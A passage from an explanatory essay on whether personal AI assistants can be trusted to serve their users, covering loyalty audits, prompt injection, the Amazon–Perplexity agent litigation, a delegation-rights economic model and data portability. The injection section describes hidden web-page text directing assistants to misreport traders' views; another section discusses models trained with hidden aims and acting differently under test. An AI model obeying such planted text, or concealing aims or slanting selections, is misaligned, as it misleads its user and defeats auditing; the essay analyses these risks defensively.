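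Owners can train a local model further, which may remove a slant they have noticed, but they can't easily confirm that it is gone from subjects they didn't test. Owners also depend on others to keep publishing good models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that access to the most capable ones depends on decisions by American executives and, for Chinese models, by the Communist Party. They expect Meta and Google to use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from their platforms, and they want democracies to fund public alternatives.

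Local models also have a practical drawback. Gwern estimates that open-weight models have historically lagged the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. This lag may matter little for summarising council papers, which a year-old model can probably do well enough. It matters more for defence, because an attacker can use the newest closed model against an assistant that runs on an older open one.

Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2025 that running a capable agent entirely on a personal device would remain infeasible for some time. Gwern's prototype would use a model of under 100 billion parameters on data-centre chips, and he recommends spending at least $1,000 a month on a full version. He cites an estimate that more efficient algorithms cut the cost of a given level of performance about threefold a year. At that rate, a $1,000-a-month system would cost about $110 a month after two years, though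 its owner would then be comparing it with better systems.

Gwern wants people to have mental sovereignty, but he argues against running such a model at home because thieves and relatives can get at a home computer, houses lose power, and most people don't want to maintain a server. He also thinks ordinary cloud services aren't private enough, partly because American law only weakly protects data that people hand to a company. He expects users to rent tamper-proof servers that can prove cryptographically which software they are running, a technique called attestation. Users could then check that nobody has replaced the model since yesterday. But attestation only identifies the model, so it would not reveal whether the model was slanted to begin with.

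### Why loyalty is hard to verify

The simplest way to find out an assistant's aim is to ask it, but the reason it gives may not be the real one. Suppose a shop owner's assistant puts a report on cycling accidents first and explains that the owner asked for local news. A tester could replace that report with an equally local one on lost parking. If the assistant moves the new report down to fifth place, being local wasn't the whole reason the first report was at the top.

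This method works only if the tester suspects the right subject. Suppose an assistant is slanted on only one topic in 500. A tester who tries 200 topics at random has a 67% chance of finding no slant, and would need to try about 1,500 to reduce that chance to 5%. Even a tester who found a slanted answer might dismiss it as an accident. A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test, which would make these odds too optimistic.

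In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested more thorough audits by training models to pursue a hidden aim and having human or automated investigators look for it. The investigators found many of the planted aims but missed some. Access to the model's parameters or training data, as well as its answers, helped. An aim that emerges by accident in training may be vaguer than a planted one, so it is uncertain how often audits of real products would fail, and an audit that finds nothing is limited evidence that an assistant serves its user.

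Most users lack the access that helps auditors. Users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers, as do outside researchers unless the company agrees to give them more access. Anyone can examine the parameters of an open-weight model, but developers often keep the training data private. Kapoor and colleagues mention an exception, the non-profit institute AI2, which publishes its models, code and data. However, its models were less capable than the leading ones. Users may therefore have to choose between an assistant that outsiders can audit well and one that does its job better.

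Users can hardly audit an assistant themselves. In practice, they would rely on an auditor, as donors rely on an accountant to check a charity's books. They would have to ask who pays the auditor and how often it repeats the work, since an audit of a model in March doesn't cover a system prompt that the deployer changes in May.

### When a web page takes over the assistant

Even an assistant loyal to its user may serve someone else if it follows a prompt injection, a hostile instruction hidden in something it reads. Suppose the shop owner asks what local traders think of the cycle lane. One page the assistant opens contains white text on a white background, telling AI systems to report that traders support the lane and to leave out parking. The model receives the shop owner's question and the page's text as one sequence of words, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words it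 should follow as instructions. If it follows the hidden text, whoever wrote the page controls what information the assistant selects for that answer.

Gwern traces the weakness to the qualities that make a chatbot useful. It will act for anyone and do almost anything, so it has no reliable way to determine whose instructions to follow. Security researchers call such a system a "confused deputy" because it uses its privileges on behalf of the wrong party. Gwern cites a case in which hackers got into prominent Instagram accounts just by asking a Meta chatbot for access. Developers can train a model to resist each known attack, but he thinks they are hardly closer to a general solution in 2026 than they were in 2021. An attacker can also reuse a successful attack, because the model doesn't learn from it.

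Attack success rates vary widely with the model, the task, the safeguards and the number of attempts allowed, so no single figure describes the risk to every assistant. Even a low rate can add up. If a hostile page succeeded 1% of the time (an invented figure) and an assistant read one such page a week, the chance of at least one takeover within a year would be about 41%. If the assistants of 50,000 residents each read the same page once, about 500 would give its author's version of what traders think.

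Gwern expects his guardian angel to resist such attacks because it would ignore commands that made no sense for its user. For example, a shop owner with no contacts in Russia has no reason to email their passwords to a Russian address, so their guardian angel would ignore a command to do so. If a request was merely unusual, it could ask the user. Gwern calls this speculation, and nobody has yet tested it on a working guardian angel.

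His argument is more convincing for theft than for the selection of information. Almost anyone would find it absurd to send passwords to a stranger, but every reader skips articles many times a day. An assistant that imitates its user could leave out the parking survey because a hidden line claims it is out of date, and this would not be out of character. People also fall for deception. Gwern describes a great-aunt who stopped trusting herself to answer the phone because of scams, and a faithful imitation of her might share that weakness as well as her values.

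A hidden instruction normally affects a chatbot only while the text remains in its conversation or stored memory, but a guardian angel that continually trains on everything it reads might permanently absorb part of the instruction. To prevent this, its developer would have to separate the user's words from those of strangers during training, which is close to the problem the design was supposed to solve.

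Kapoor and colleagues instead propose that agents carry credentials identifying who is responsible for them, and that independent clearinghouses check transactions between agents for fraud and prompt injection. This could help when the shop owner's agent buys from a seller's agent. It would help less with news, because an assistant that reads only credentialed sources would miss a tenant's blog or a council document on an old website.

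### Whether a platform may shut out a user's agent

A user's choices also have little effect if the assistant can't reach the information. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which could log into customers' Amazon accounts, compare products and place orders for them. A similar dispute could arise if the shop owner had an assistant log into their newspaper subscription and the publisher objected.

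Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and an earlier case seemed to favour it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes that case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon, but higher courts suspended the order during the appeal and it never took effect, according to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

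On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. It reasoned that the law punishes a person who enters a computer system without permission, and that the user was the person who entered Amazon's system because Comet's assistant is a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the software's design was decisive because the user's own browser sent the requests to Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It left its ruling in place when Amazon challenged it in September.

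The ruling helps advocates of user control only to a limited extent. It favours agents that act through the user's device and may not protect one that does the same work from a company's servers, such as the rented machines Gwern prefers. It also leaves platforms free to sue for breach of contract, and a finding that an agent's maker is not a hacker doesn't oblige a website to give the agent access.

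Amazon used this freedom in September, when it blocked Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent broke the terms they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

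Amazon also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products that ignore their shopping history. That is a loss for customers who like those pages, but an agent advocate would bypass them deliberately to apply the user's own ranking. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity argues that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they don't look at advertisements. Both explanations could be true. A victory for the agents' makers would not necessarily free the user, since Meta is also a platform company and would gain the position that Amazon lost.

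Amazon filed an amended complaint in September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. On 1 December 2026 a judge dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). American law has therefore not settled whether people may use any agent they like in their own accounts.

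### An economic model of the dispute

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask who should decide whether a user's software agent may operate on a platform. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what the holder may already do by hand. The holder can withdraw this right at any time, and it never covers more than the holder's own permissions. They compare three arrangements: the platform may refuse any agent, the user may bring any agent, or the platform must admit certified agents and may refuse the others.

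A platform's power to block agents discourages investment in them, a problem economists call hold-up. Suppose an agent's maker spends 4 to adapt its product to a shopping site, and the result is worth 10. Once the maker has spent the money, the site can threaten to block the agent unless it gets 7 of the 10. The maker would keep 3 and lose 1 overall, so a maker that foresees this won't adapt its product. Giving users a right to use their agents on the site removes the threat, but the maker then spends too little on preventing data leaks, fraud and overloaded servers because it doesn't bear all their costs.

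In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's maker and the platform each decide how much to invest and then divide the gains according to what each contributes. Zhang and Xu ran the model with one set of assumed numbers. In the ideal case, where every party receives the full return on its investment, the agent's maker invests 1.89.

| Who controls access | Investment by the agent's maker | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
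|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certification | 1.96 | 9.5% |

An unconditional right for users improved matters only slightly, and certification did much better. But Zhang and Xu chose the numerical values to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real market. Certification's advantage also depends on setting the standard well, since it beat both alternatives over only about 17% of the range of standards they tried. The best standard required more investment than the agent's maker would choose without help, so a government might have to subsidise the investment.

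How user control compares with platform control may also differ between shops and social networks. Zhang and Xu's second example is a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. An agent that summarises a user's messages also reads what friends wrote, without their consent. When the researchers adjusted the model to resemble such a network, user control and platform control gave almost equal results.

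Certification in this model covers safety and accountability, such as clear permission from the user, limits on data and records that others can inspect. The main gap for an information diet is that an assistant could meet all these requirements and still put a sponsor's article first. Kapoor and colleagues would also let credentials certify an agent's duty of loyalty, but while loyalty remains so hard to verify, such a credential would mainly record a promise. The choice of certifier also matters. Platforms know their own systems best, but a platform that certified agents itself could use the process to keep out rivals.

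### Leaving with one's data

Rules on data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, don't settle whether an agent may enter an account. Zhang and Xu discuss European laws that strengthen people's rights to obtain or move their data, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Markets Act also requires some large platforms to work with other services. A platform could let the shop owner download every message and purchase but still forbid an agent to operate the account, and an agent could work inside the account without moving any data elsewhere. Interoperability rules usually concern standard connections between services, so they may also leave open whether an agent can use the pages that people use.

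Portability matters more when the user wants to replace the assistant itself. Kapoor and colleagues expect years of shared history to make a general assistant harder to leave than a single website. ChatGPT can already draw on all of a user's past conversations, and Gemini can use their search history. As an invented example, suppose the shop owner's current assistant selects well 85% of the time, while a new one would start at 70% and reach 90% after three months. An owner who tries the new one for a week will probably go back, even though it would select better than the old one within three months. If the owner could bring their history and the new assistant started at 83%, the trial would be a much fairer comparison.

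A user who wants to switch assistants may need more than a file of old conversations, because much of what an assistant has learned about them may be in strings of numbers that only its own model can use. Gwern's proposed "guardian angel" would partly solve this by keeping a chronological log of everything relevant, adding new entries without changing old ones. Its owner could train a new model from the log at any time, and so could change the model, the host or both. They would still have to pay for the training and, unless they ran the model themselves, hand an intimate record to another company.

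Transferring everything to a new assistant can also carry over the old one's omissions. If the old assistant hid parking stories from a shop owner for three years, the log will have no record of the owner reading them, and a new assistant trained on it may hide them too. The user might do better to transfer their own questions, instructions and corrections but not the record of what they clicked. This requires an export that separates what the user wrote from what the old assistant selected or inferred.
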